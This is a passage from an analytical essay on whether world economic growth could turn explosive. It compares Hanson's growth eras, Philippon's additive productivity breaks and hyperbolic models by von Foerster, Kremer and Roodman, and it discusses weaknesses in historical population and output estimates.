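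The limit on the economy's size seems to support a very low prior on explosive growth this century, but it also implies that centuries like ours are rare. At 30% a year, the economy would reach the limit in about 600 years, so even if civilization lasted a million centuries, no more than about six could grow that fast throughout. No more than about 82 could grow at even 2%, so a uniform prior would give about a 1 in 12,000 chance of living in one of them, and we do. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that this century would be typical without explosive growth.

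MacAskill considers this the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential. He reasons that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time comes during unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. But this does not favour our century over the next few dozen, and 10% spread evenly over 100 centuries is only 0.1% per century. Karnofsky also arrives at about 1 in 1,000, by assuming a 10% chance that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within 100 centuries. He accepts that he still bears a burden of proof.

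The limit also leaves open how growth will end. Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as possibilities. He thinks gradual stagnation is not the most likely, because growth has mostly accelerated in the past. Davidson finds stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth would probably mean slower growth in the number of researchers.

The limit is a good reason to stop thinking of steady growth as permanent, but it is weak evidence that an explosion will happen in the next hundred years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky describes a common response as "Call me in a few thousand years". If 2% growth must end within 82 centuries, and is equally likely to end in each, the chance that it ends in this one is 1.2%. If the three endings were also equally likely, the chance of an explosion would be 0.4%.

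### How strong the prior has to be

A forecaster who still finds one of these comparisons convincing can account for it by adding years or doublings without a transition to the formula for the chance of a transition. The table shows how many they would need to add to lower the chance for the next century to a given level, assuming Jeffreys' prior and two observed transitions.

| Chance of a transition in the next century | Event-free years to add | Event-free doublings to add |
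|---|---|---|
| 10% | none (already 2.1%) | 84 |
| 1% | 12,800 | 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 238,000 | 10,700 |

Reaching 1% takes a period slightly longer than the record on the calendar clock, but 1,050 doublings on the doubling clock. Nobody could ever observe that many, because the economy would reach Karnofsky's limit after about 233 more doublings. Someone who counts in doublings and still wants a 1% figure needs a specific reason to think another transition is almost impossible, such as a physical or economic barrier.

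With priors of this form, updating on the two past transitions multiplies a small starting chance by up to five. The relative increase remains significant however small the starting chance is, but if that chance is below about 0.2% a century, the result stays under 1%.

The forecaster might also be wrong about the prior. Suppose someone is 99% sure that transitions come once in 100,000 centuries, which is MacAskill's figure, and gives the other 1% to a rate of once in 100 centuries. Two transitions in 12,000 years are about 300,000 times more probable at the faster rate. The odds in favor of the faster rate therefore rise from 1 to 99 to about 3,000 to 1, and the chance of a transition in the next century rises from about 0.01% to about 1%. If only the Industrial Revolution counts, the likelihood ratio is about 300, and the forecaster ends up 75% sure of the faster rate. The slower rate remains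 more probable after both transitions only if the forecaster initially gave the faster one less than about 1 chance in 300,000.

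## Growth history as a series of separate eras

Counting growth transitions makes sense only if the record divides into eras with jumps between them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, treated these eras as real and tried to measure them. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to ask whether a still faster era is possible. Hanson wrote the first version in 1998 and revised it several times in 2000. His figures below come from the May 2000 revision.

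### Fitting the eras

Hanson starts from DeLong's estimates of world output, which go back to 1 million BCE. DeLong had almost no direct evidence on output before the last two centuries, so he inferred it from population. Among poor people, faster population growth goes with slightly higher incomes, and he used that relationship to estimate income per person. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Only those two of the 54 data points in his series fall before 10,000 BCE. The genetic research he relies on could not rule out steady exponential growth over that period, but it did not show that growth was steady.

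Hanson first models output as a sum of exponentials, each with a fixed doubling time. A slow exponential that starts large dominates the total until a faster one that started small overtakes it. Four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fit the series with an average error of 1.8%. Three of them correspond to hunting, farming and industry, but the 58-year one, which dominates from 1730 to 1903, corresponds to no obvious era. He suspects it appears only because a plain sum cannot produce a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution.

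To allow for gradual transitions, he combines the modes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES). If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is the plain sum. Raising a makes the switch sharper, as when two modes compete for the same land and workers, and lowering it makes the switch more gradual, as when each mode helps the other. Total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is y^a/(x^a + y^a).

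The best fit has a = 2.4 for farming and a = 0.094 for industry. The weight on farming then rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, only 1% of the time output took to double under hunting. The weight on industry makes the same rise in about 430 years, between roughly 1800 and 2230, which is almost half the time output took to double under farming. Hanson's explanation for the difference is that farming displaced hunting, whereas industry and farming improved each other.

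| Era | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous era | Doublings of output due to the era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The top row refers to the size of the largest animal brains, not to an economy. Hanson includes it because human-like economies could not exist before human-sized brains, but he admits that it is not directly comparable with the other rows.

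The 6.3-year doubling time in the bottom row means growth of 11.6% a year, which the world economy has not yet reached. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In the CES model, growth was slower then because the industrial transition was only half complete.

### From the eras to the next transition

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes it will resemble the earlier ones in how much faster it is than its predecessor and how much output grows before it arrives. He treats each past era as one draw from a fixed distribution.

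He estimates how fast the next era would grow by dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the past speed-ups. Dividing by 150, 250 and 140 gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He estimates when that era would begin by calculating when industry will have produced as many doublings as an earlier era did. Using farming gives 1976 and using hunting gives 1996, both already past when he wrote. Using the growth of brains gives 2072.

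He also counts doublings a second way, by how many times each mode's own output doubled while that mode dominated. In the CES model, industry starts to dominate in 2020, so 7.6 or 8.9 doublings of 6.3 years each would last until 2067 or 2075, and the 16 doublings of brain size until 2120. The forecast of a transition "within the next century" therefore depends either on this second way of counting or on the growth of animal brains.

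| | Sum of four exponentials | CES combination |
|---|---|---|
| Next doubling time | 18 days, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Date, by output added in earlier economic eras | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
| Date, by output added, using brain growth | 2162 | 2072 |
| Date, by each mode's own doublings | | 2067, 2075 or 2120 |

The sum of exponentials and the CES model have the same number of free parameters, and the CES model's total squared error is only 8.5% lower. Yet a forecaster who prefers the CES model expects the next economy to double about every two weeks, which would multiply output by tens of millions in a year. The sum of exponentials allows a doubling time of four years, or growth of 19% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive.

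Either kind of transition could come with little warning. In Hanson's example, a growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks raises the growth rate in 2041 by 6% of its previous value, for example from 3% to about 3.2%. The effect in 2040 is less than a tenth of that. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### Changing forecasts

Hanson's published forecasts varied widely within a few years, although they drew on nearly the same history. On 1 June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) used a different model, based on the supply of investment, and put the switch to fast growth about 150 years away. Four days later, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) announced the growth-modes paper and forecast a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

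By March 2000, Hanson expected the transition within a century, with the economy then doubling in weeks (Hanson 2000, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*). In the December 2000 abstract, he shortened the doubling time to days but wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this. In a later popular account, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson forecasts a doubling time between a week and a month. He says the transition is either already overdue or due around 2075, and that its most likely cause is machines that can replace human workers.

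Hanson's June 1998 forecast ranges from growth below the 30% threshold for explosive growth to growth of about 4,000-fold a year. This range resembles the results from the sum of exponentials, while his later forecasts of doubling times measured in weeks match the CES results. Much of the change probably came from how he modelled the transitions between eras. Nearly all his forecasts are far above the threshold, so their disagreement matters more for when the next mode would come than for whether it would be explosive.

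### Tests of the model

Hanson checked his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the twentieth century, when output rose 37-fold. The sum-of-exponentials model forecast a 35-fold rise. The CES model, which he prefers, forecast a 22-fold rise because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the doubling time for industry was almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concludes that the models estimate growth rates more reliably than the dates of transitions.

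The years since 2000 are a stricter test, because Hanson could not have seen them when he chose his equations. Output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 under the CES parameters, and about 2.4-fold under the sum of exponentials. It only doubled, by Roodman's figures. The CES model also implies that growth should have been speeding up, with output doubling every 12.6 years by 2019. Christiano, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, observes that the recent slowdown is surprising even on Hanson's view of history.

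This failure also affects the forecast dates. At 3% growth, each doubling takes 23 years, so 7.6 to 8.9 doublings from 2020 would take until about 2195 to 2225, not 2067 to 2075.

Hanson later looked for support in archaeology. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. Many researchers had instead proposed a sudden revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, a transition that his model lacks. He cites evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than previously thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later villages.

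These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't measure growth, and a continuous acceleration would also produce a gradual build-up. The prediction also conflicts with his own best fit, the CES model. A rise lasting 95,000 years is about as gradual as the industrial transition, relative to the doubling time before each, but the CES model makes the switch to farming much sharper.

### Smaller breaks

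The economist Thomas Philippon also divides the past into separate periods, but his are shorter and the changes between them are much smaller. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) studies total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. It argues that TFP grows by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than by a roughly constant percentage, as economists usually assume. If American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. This was 2.5% growth at first but only about 1% after 60 years, because the same gain was added to a higher level.

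To test this, he fitted both models to American data for 1947 to 1983 and used them to predict TFP up to 2019. The constant-percentage model's forecasts were much too high, while those of the constant-amount, or additive, model were close. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares the models on data back to 1890. The evidence is inconclusive until about 1960, but by 2022 it overwhelmingly favours the additive model, even for someone who initially favoured the constant-percentage one. In a sample of 23 countries, the constant-percentage model's ten-year forecast errors are 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. The results do not rule out models in which TFP gains rise slightly over time.

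The yearly gain occasionally changes. Philippon finds one such break in American data since 1890, around 1930, after the large-scale adoption of electricity. He finds earlier breaks, around 1650 and 1830, in British data on output per person going back to 1500. In his model, the growth rate falls towards zero until another break raises it.

There have been three breaks since 1500, which implies a chance of about 0.6% a year. Counting only from 1890, there has been one, which implies about 0.8%. If the chance is between 0.5% and 1% a year, the chance of at least one break in the next century is between 39% and 63%.

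A break of this kind is far smaller than a transition to explosive growth. By Jones and colleagues' estimates, the yearly gain in American TFP rose about 3.5-fold between the early 1930s and 1950. The level of TFP was rising too, so the growth rate rose only from about 1.5% to 2%. If a similar break happened all at once today, TFP growth of 1% would become 3.5%. In standard models, extra investment would make output growth rise by about 1.5 times as much as TFP growth. Even if the whole world economy benefited equally, its growth would rise from 3% to just under 7%, and then start to fall.

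The probability of "another transition" therefore depends heavily on what counts as a transition. The table shows the results of applying Jeffreys' prior to three kinds of event over the same period, 1500 to 2019, with time measured in years.

| Event | Times since 1500 | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Break in yearly productivity gains | 3 | 46% |
| Tenfold rise in the growth rate of GWP | 1 | 23% |
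| GWP growth above 30% a year | 0 | 8% |

The 23% estimate is about eleven times the estimate for the same kind of event over the full 12,000 years, because it covers a short period that happens to include the Industrial Revolution. The 8% estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, and the other two weak priors would give 0% and 16%.

Even for Hanson's eras, the number of transitions can depend on the model and growth rate used. Industry passes a threshold of growth 100 times as fast as in the farming era if we use the 6.3-year doubling time from his CES model, but with a doubling time of 15 years, growth is only about 60 times as fast. The sum-of-exponentials model splits the rise of industry into two transitions, around 1730 and 1903. A forecaster who counts small breaks to get a high frequency cannot then assume that the next one will be as large as the Industrial Revolution.

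### The missing theory

Roodman's main objection to the episodic model is that it lacks a compact theory. In a hyperbolic model, the current level of output alone determines the current growth rate. Roodman would like a similarly small set of equations for eras, in which the present state of the economy determines how it changes next and the equations themselves produce the jumps between eras. In his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he writes that he has seen none.

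Roodman notes that Hanson's equations, taken literally, imply that every later economic revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, but on too small a scale to detect. This is hard to believe. If industry produced enough in 1903 to support ten billion people at subsistence level, and had been doubling every 15 years, its output in the year 900 would have been less than a billionth of what one person needs to live.

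Hanson offers a more plausible account, in which a new growth mode cannot begin until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. In one variant, a larger economy also has more chances to discover the new mode. This account links transitions to the state of the economy, but it does not explain why there should be another mode or why it should be a hundred times faster.

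Roodman adds that an endless series of such eras would also lead to infinite output. If output doubled nine times in each era and each era's growth were 150 times faster than the last, an era with a two-week doubling time would last about four months and the next less than a day. Hanson considers an infinite series unreasonable and expects growth to hit physical limits within a few decades of the next transition. Still, treating growth as a series of eras does not by itself eliminate extreme forecasts.

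Ben Garfinkel, replying to Roodman's comment on his post, says that most prominent economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution as a real change in how economies grew. Robert Allen, for example, argues that trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. Invention then replaced trade as the driver of growth, and this growth spread abroad. Garfinkel also points out that the revolution began in Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made very little technological progress. This is hard to explain with any theory in which growth depends mainly on population size.

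Christiano is less convinced by the long lists of differences between farming and industrial societies. He argues that if growth depends on many separate factors, it should rise gradually unless something made all the factors change together. Garfinkel answers that historians do see causal links between these changes, though he finds none of the explanations fully satisfying.

Economists also have formal theories of regime change. In one common type, farming and industry are separate sectors, and growth speeds up once technology has advanced far enough for industry to overtake farming. Roodman himself cites more than a dozen papers on such transitions, including one by Charles Jones that fits a model to data from 25,000 BCE onwards. But most of these models were designed to reproduce the Industrial Revolution, and they assume both regimes from the start. They make a jump between eras plausible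 in theory, but give no reason to expect a third regime. The lack of a theory is therefore a bigger problem for Hanson's forecasts than for his description of the past.

Historical explanations can weaken the case for extrapolation. If high wages and cheap coal caused the Industrial Revolution, we can infer little from the number of doublings since then about when something comparable will happen. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and puts significant weight on the possibility that all of them have already happened. Garfinkel thinks that anyone fully convinced of the episodic model should still put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, but he doesn't say when it would come.

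## Growth history as one continuous acceleration

The hyperbolic model, unlike the episodic model, has a compact rule: the larger the economy, the faster it grows. Electrical engineers were the first to show that such a rule fits human history, and they applied it to population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and join forces against nature. Population models usually assume instead that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle.

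They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best-fitting curve reached an infinite population in 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. That is about Friday, 13 November 2026, which is von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020). The joke about the date was deliberate, but the curve fit the data with a typical error of about 7%.

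The formula divides 179 billion by roughly the number of years left until that date. The table compares its results with the population figures in Roodman's series, which come from the United Nations for the most recent years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

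The formula held up for more than thirty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the date, though on Roodman's figures the two were about level by then. After that, the prediction quickly rose above the actual population. For early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the real number is a little over eight billion.

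### Why the curve reaches infinity

Let y be output or population. The hyperbolic model sets its growth rate at s × y^B, so the amount added per unit of time is:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

The easiest way to solve this is to follow y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Its rate of change is −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt. Substituting the first equation cancels every power of y and leaves −sB, which is constant. While y climbs ever faster, y^(−B) therefore falls in a straight line from its starting value:

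y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

If B is above zero, this line reaches zero at the date t_c = y₀^(−B)/(sB), and y^(−B) can only be zero if y is infinite. Solving for y gives:

y = (sB × (t_c − t))^(−1/B)

The growth rate at the start is s × y₀^B, so the time left until t_c is 1/(B × current growth rate). For example, an economy with B = 0.5 that is growing at 1% a year would reach t_c in 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years.

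| Year | Output | Growth rate at that moment | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 200 |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 100 |
| 150 | 16 | 4% | 50 |
| 180 | 100 | 10% | 20 |
| 190 | 400 | 20% | 10 |
| 199 | 40,000 | 200% | 1 |

Most of this history would look uneventful to people living through it. Annual growth takes a century to rise from 1% to 2%, and passes 30% only about seven years before the end.

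When B = 1, y is inversely proportional to the time left, which is almost exactly the 1960 population formula. When B = 0.5, y is inversely proportional to the square of the time left. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that the first curve fits world population between the years 1 and 1973, and the second fits world output.

The same paper also fits the B = 1 curve to output. The curve accounts for 99.6% of the variation over those two thousand years, but it becomes infinite in 1987. Despite the close fit, its output for 1986, 13 years after the fitted period ends, is $228 trillion, nearly ten times the figure in Roodman's series.

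### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offers an economic explanation for the acceleration. Inventing a plough takes the same effort whether a village or a continent uses it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population.

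For most of history, better technology raised the population rather than income per person. Extra food allowed more children to survive, and the population grew until income per person fell back to near subsistence. The larger population then had more ideas, which raised output again.

With land fixed, output is A × p^α, where A is technology and p is population. Income per person is then A × p^(α−1). For this to stay constant, population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Kremer suggests one third as a generous value for 1−α, the share of output that goes to landowners, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Technology's growth rate is proportional to p, so population's growth rate is too, as in the hyperbolic model with B = 1.

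Kremer built on a 1988 model by Ronald Lee, which has a similar feedback loop between people and ideas but explains innovation differently. Lee followed Ester Boserup, who argued that crowding forces people to adopt new methods. Kremer objects that rising incomes should then have reduced the effort people put into inventing, whereas income and innovation rose together. In Lee's equations, unlike Kremer's, growth depends on the logarithms of population and technology, so, as Roodman points out, it can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any finite date. Whether the feedback loop leads to infinity at a finite date therefore depends on how strong the feedback is.

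Ideas may get harder to find as technology advances, which could weaken the argument. Kremer considers an extreme case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Population growth would then be proportional to p^(2/3), so it would still accelerate, but less sharply.

Kremer estimates B at about 1.0 to 1.2 from world population data when he gives longer periods more weight, though the population figures before 1700 are disputed. He also runs a test that does not rely on world totals. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from one another. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500.

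The regions that started with more people ended up more densely populated. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's despite its more favourable climate, and its people lacked boomerangs and fire-making. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that the five regions would have had a 1 in 120 chance of falling in this order if technology were unrelated to initial population.

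This evidence is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and five cases are too few to separate those causes from population. The numbers fit less well than the ranking. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer has to assume a feedback about six times as strong as in his main estimate from world data, and the model then predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. He attributes part of the gap to uncertain starting populations and differences in land.

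The theory applies to regions that cannot exchange ideas, so it does not predict that the larger of two connected countries will innovate faster. Kremer's example is Belgium, which was richer than the more populous Zaire because it made better use of technology from everywhere. This limit partly answers Garfinkel's point that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain rather than China. But it also means the theory does little to explain why it began in Britain.

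In modern times, the loop has broken because more output no longer leads to more people. In Kremer's fuller model, people have fewer children once they become rich enough, so population growth eventually falls. In his data it peaked at 2.0% a year in the 1960s, just after von Foerster and his colleagues published their formula. For GWP to keep accelerating, more output must now lead to more ideas in some other way, such as through spending on research.

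Roodman generalizes the loop by letting society reinvest output in technology, capital, population and skills. When every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. He simulates two such economies that start with the same population, one with 0.3% more of everything else. That one explodes around 1800, while the other sinks into permanent poverty.

Standard growth models avoid this instability by assuming that some inputs, usually labour and technology, grow at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman concludes that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. That is a fair criticism of treating steady growth as the natural state of an economy, but it does not show that all inputs still respond to output today. The fall in birth rates suggests that labour, at least, does not.

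### Building shocks into the model

Plagues, wars and lucky inventions push an economy off any smooth curve. In a hyperbolic model, a shock to output also changes all later growth, so it is a mistake to treat shocks as errors around a fixed curve, as the simplest statistical method does. If the economy in the example above lost a quarter of its output in year 0, its growth rate would drop from 1% to 0.87%, and output would reach infinity in 231 years instead of 200. The same loss ten years before output was due to reach infinity would delay that point by only a year and a half.

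Kremer's method allows for some of this by predicting each period's growth rate from the population at its start. But it adds just one shock per period, whether the period lasts ten years or thousands. Shocks early in a long period would affect growth for the rest of that period.

Roodman therefore adds a small random shock at every instant. His model combines these shocks with reinvestment, which makes growth rise with output, and a constant rate of depreciation. It describes many possible histories instead of a single curve, including histories in which people invent the wheel a thousand years earlier or never invent it.

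Without shocks or depreciation, the quantity Y^(−B), where Y is GWP, falls to zero in a straight line. Shocks and depreciation make its path jagged, and it can turn back upwards. Economists already use this kind of process in finance, and an exact formula gives the probability of each later value. To use the formula, Roodman has to tie the size of the shocks to the other parts of the model, and he warns that this may misstate how random history was.

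Fitting the model means estimating four numbers: s, B, the depreciation rate and the size of the shocks. For any trial values, the formula gives the probability of each GWP figure given the one before it. A computer combines these probabilities over the whole series and searches for the values that make the record most probable. The oldest figures count about a third as much as modern ones because they are so uncertain. Roodman checked the method on simulated histories in which he knew the true B. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for a method like Kremer's.

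For GWP since 10,000 BCE, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by a little under half. Starting from output in 2019, the median date of explosion, meaning infinite output, is 2047, and the chance that it never happens is about 10^−69. Infinite output is a much stronger condition than 30% growth. The paper is dated June 2020 and its data end in 2019, although it was not posted to the preprint server arXiv until May 2026.

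The 2047 date depends on the model's overestimate of current growth. With Roodman's values for s and B, the world economy should have been growing at about 7% a year in 2019, which leaves about 26 years under the rule for the time left. Actual growth was closer to 3%, and at that rate the same B would leave about 60 years, until roughly 2080. This gap is part of a longer period, since 1960, in which growth has fallen short of the model.

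### How much the data matter

Roodman refits the model to several versions of the GWP series.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Since 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Since 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Since 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
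| Preferred, with uncertain early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with uncertain early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series since 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Every version gives a B well above zero and implies an explosion this century. Changing the ancient figures affects these results surprisingly little, even though the two adjustments divide or multiply the earliest figures by about 2.7.

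The recent data matter more. Using every year after 1950 instead of every tenth year delays the predicted explosion by about two decades. Roodman prefers the sparser data because short-lived booms and slumps in the yearly figures could bias B downwards. That is reasonable, but if the model were correct, the spacing of the observations should hardly matter. The delay suggests that the model misses something about growth since 1950.

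If the preferred series ends in 2000, the median date for the explosion is 2031. Extending the series to 2019 moves the median to 2047, so it stays about 30 years beyond the end of the data. The fit to DeLong's series put the median at 2022, which has passed.

Other measures of growth give less consistent answers. For population alone, Roodman estimates B at 0.56 and the median explosion year at 2175. His B is about half Kremer's, even though they use similar population data, so the estimate also depends heavily on statistical method. For output per person, B is 1.7 for the world and 0.95 for France, which Roodman uses to represent the frontier. Both fits are poor. If the model starts in 10,000 BCE with either set of values, its median path explodes before 6600 BCE.

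Roodman also finds that the model's errors do not look random in any of the four main versions of the GWP data, because observations above or below the forecast tend to come in runs. A statistical test strongly favours his model over one with a constant growth rate throughout history, but few people would defend constant growth over 12,000 years. The test does not compare his model with one that divides history into separate eras.

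### What a chance of 10^−69 means

The fitted model gives a probability of only 10^−69 that the economy avoids an explosion. The probability is so small because B is above zero, which means that output in the model either becomes infinite or decays towards zero. To avoid an explosion, random shocks would have to shrink GWP from $74 trillion to around $69 million, the level below which depreciation outweighs reinvestment. An output of $69 million would support about 170,000 people at subsistence.

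The 10^−69 figure is thus the chance of a millionfold collapse through ordinary bad luck. The fitted model gives no probability to steady 2% growth or a gentle levelling off, the outcomes most economists expect. Roodman's equations can produce steady or slowing growth with other values of s and B, but a B well above zero fits the record since 10,000 BCE better. The forecast assumes that the values that best fit the whole record will also hold in future, so the 10^−69 leaves out the chance that growth now follows a different rule.

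A forecaster has to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. Suppose someone is 99% sure the model is right and sees an even chance of no explosion if it is wrong. Their overall probability of no explosion is then 0.5%, almost all of it from the 1% chance that the model is wrong. If they are only 50% sure of the model, that probability is 25%. In both cases, replacing the model's 10^−69 with 10^−20 would make no visible difference.

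The exponent is also unstable, ranging from −154 to −44 across the four main versions of the data. With yearly data and a start in 1 million BCE, the model gives a 98% chance that humanity would never have taken off. In Roodman's illustration, only one of 99 simulated histories takes off. He says that either our ancestors were very lucky or the model is "substantially incomplete—which surely it is".

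### The objection that infinite output is impossible

Roodman agrees that output cannot become infinite. When a model predicts infinity, a factor that could safely be left out at lower values has become important. He suggests three candidates for that factor.

One simplification is that the equations assume the economy reinvests output instantly, when building a factory or spreading an idea takes time. The delay may not matter when growth is 1% a year, but it would at 1% an hour. Including it would keep output from becoming infinite, although output could still become enormous.

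Another is human choice. The model fixes how reinvestment responds to output, whereas people could foresee drastic changes and decide to consume, save or invest differently. The third is nature, because production needs usable energy, and the sun and the Earth's interior supply a limited amount. Roodman simulates an economy with natural resources that slowly renew themselves but that production uses up. As the explosion approaches, resources collapse and output falls to zero, so including resources removes the infinity without making the economy more stable.

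Roodman therefore takes the projection as a sign of the economy's direction and instability. Output might rise very far, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might destroy something it depends on and collapse. He thinks the long record suggests that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look.

This reading is vaguer than a date and harder to test. But although infinite output is impossible, explosive growth is not ruled out. On Roodman's fitted curve, growth passes 30% a year when GWP is roughly a dozen times its 2019 level. Lowering the curve to match actual growth of 3% raises that threshold to about 65 times the 2019 level. Both economies would be large but finite, so the model could be right about explosive growth even if it fails well before output becomes infinite.

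It could also fail much sooner. The 1960 population curve was just as impossible in the long run, but population stopped following it long before the Earth ran out of room, when growth had barely reached 2% a year, because people chose to have fewer children.

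## How far the historical data can tell the two models apart

Both models can reproduce the acceleration of the last three centuries, so data from that period do little to distinguish them. They differ on the long period between the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The hyperbolic model implies that growth was speeding up during that time, because output was rising, while the episodic model doesn't require any acceleration until the industrial era began.

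By Kremer's figures, world population was on average about six times as large between 1500 and 1750 as in the last thousand years BCE. If the population growth rate is proportional to population (B = 1), it should have been about six times as high in the later period. With B = 0.55, about what Roodman estimates, it should have been 2.7 times as high, and in a steady farming era it should have stayed the same. In Kremer's data, the rate was 0.12% a year in the earlier period and 0.21% in the later one, or about 1.7 times as high. This falls between the two models' predictions, and growth was below 0.1% a year during the fifteen centuries separating the two periods. Which model fits better therefore depends on how accurate the figures are.

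### Where the ancient figures come from

Most long-run population series draw on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Kremer, Roodman and Angus Maddison all used it, and Maddison's estimates of past output are the basis of most GWP series. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones gave figures for the population of Germany before the late Middle Ages, though they admitted that there was almost no evidence on it.

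Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, works out how these population estimates were made. Some were worked backwards from the first census. Others were made by assuming constant growth, copying the growth rate of a similar country, or guessing how many people a given kind of economy could support. Afghanistan, for example, is given half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. The figures for Burma start in 400 BCE, although the earliest evidence cited is a count of houses in 1783. Rounding adds more error. Portugal's population seems to grow by 39% in the fifteenth century, but the rounded figures are compatible with anything from about 20% to 60%.

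Guinnane mainly criticises studies that compare countries. Some of these errors should cancel out in a world total, but those that come from a shared assumption will not. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman notes that they are not independent, because authors copied or adjusted earlier figures. HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use, has much wider margins of error, at 25% either way in 1700, 75% in 1 CE and 100% in 10,000 BCE. Its compilers do not say how likely the true figure is to fall within those margins.

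Estimates of ancient output require a further guess about income. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a person in 10,000 BCE, takes Maddison's estimates for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500, and fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling from $551 to $541 during the century of the Black Death, although incomes in Europe probably rose after the plague. DeLong's method implies that income rose by about a fifth between 1 CE and 1000 and then hardly changed until 1500. Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall and then a rise of a quarter over the same two periods. GWP figures for the years before 1500 therefore add little independent evidence to the population figures.

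The prehistoric figures are even less reliable. Hanson's series puts the population at half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman checked the source and found that the source's own figures for inhabited area and population density multiply to 9.65 million people.

### The population in 1 CE

A test for acceleration during the farming era depends heavily on the population estimate for 1 CE, because a higher figure means more growth before that date and less after it. In the table, the figures for 10,000 BCE (4 million) and 1500 (425 million) are Kremer's, and the figure for 1 CE varies across HYDE's range.

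| Population in 1 CE | Growth a year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth a year, 1 CE to 1500 | Later growth relative to earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 million (75% lower) | 0.024% | 0.154% | 6.5 times as fast |
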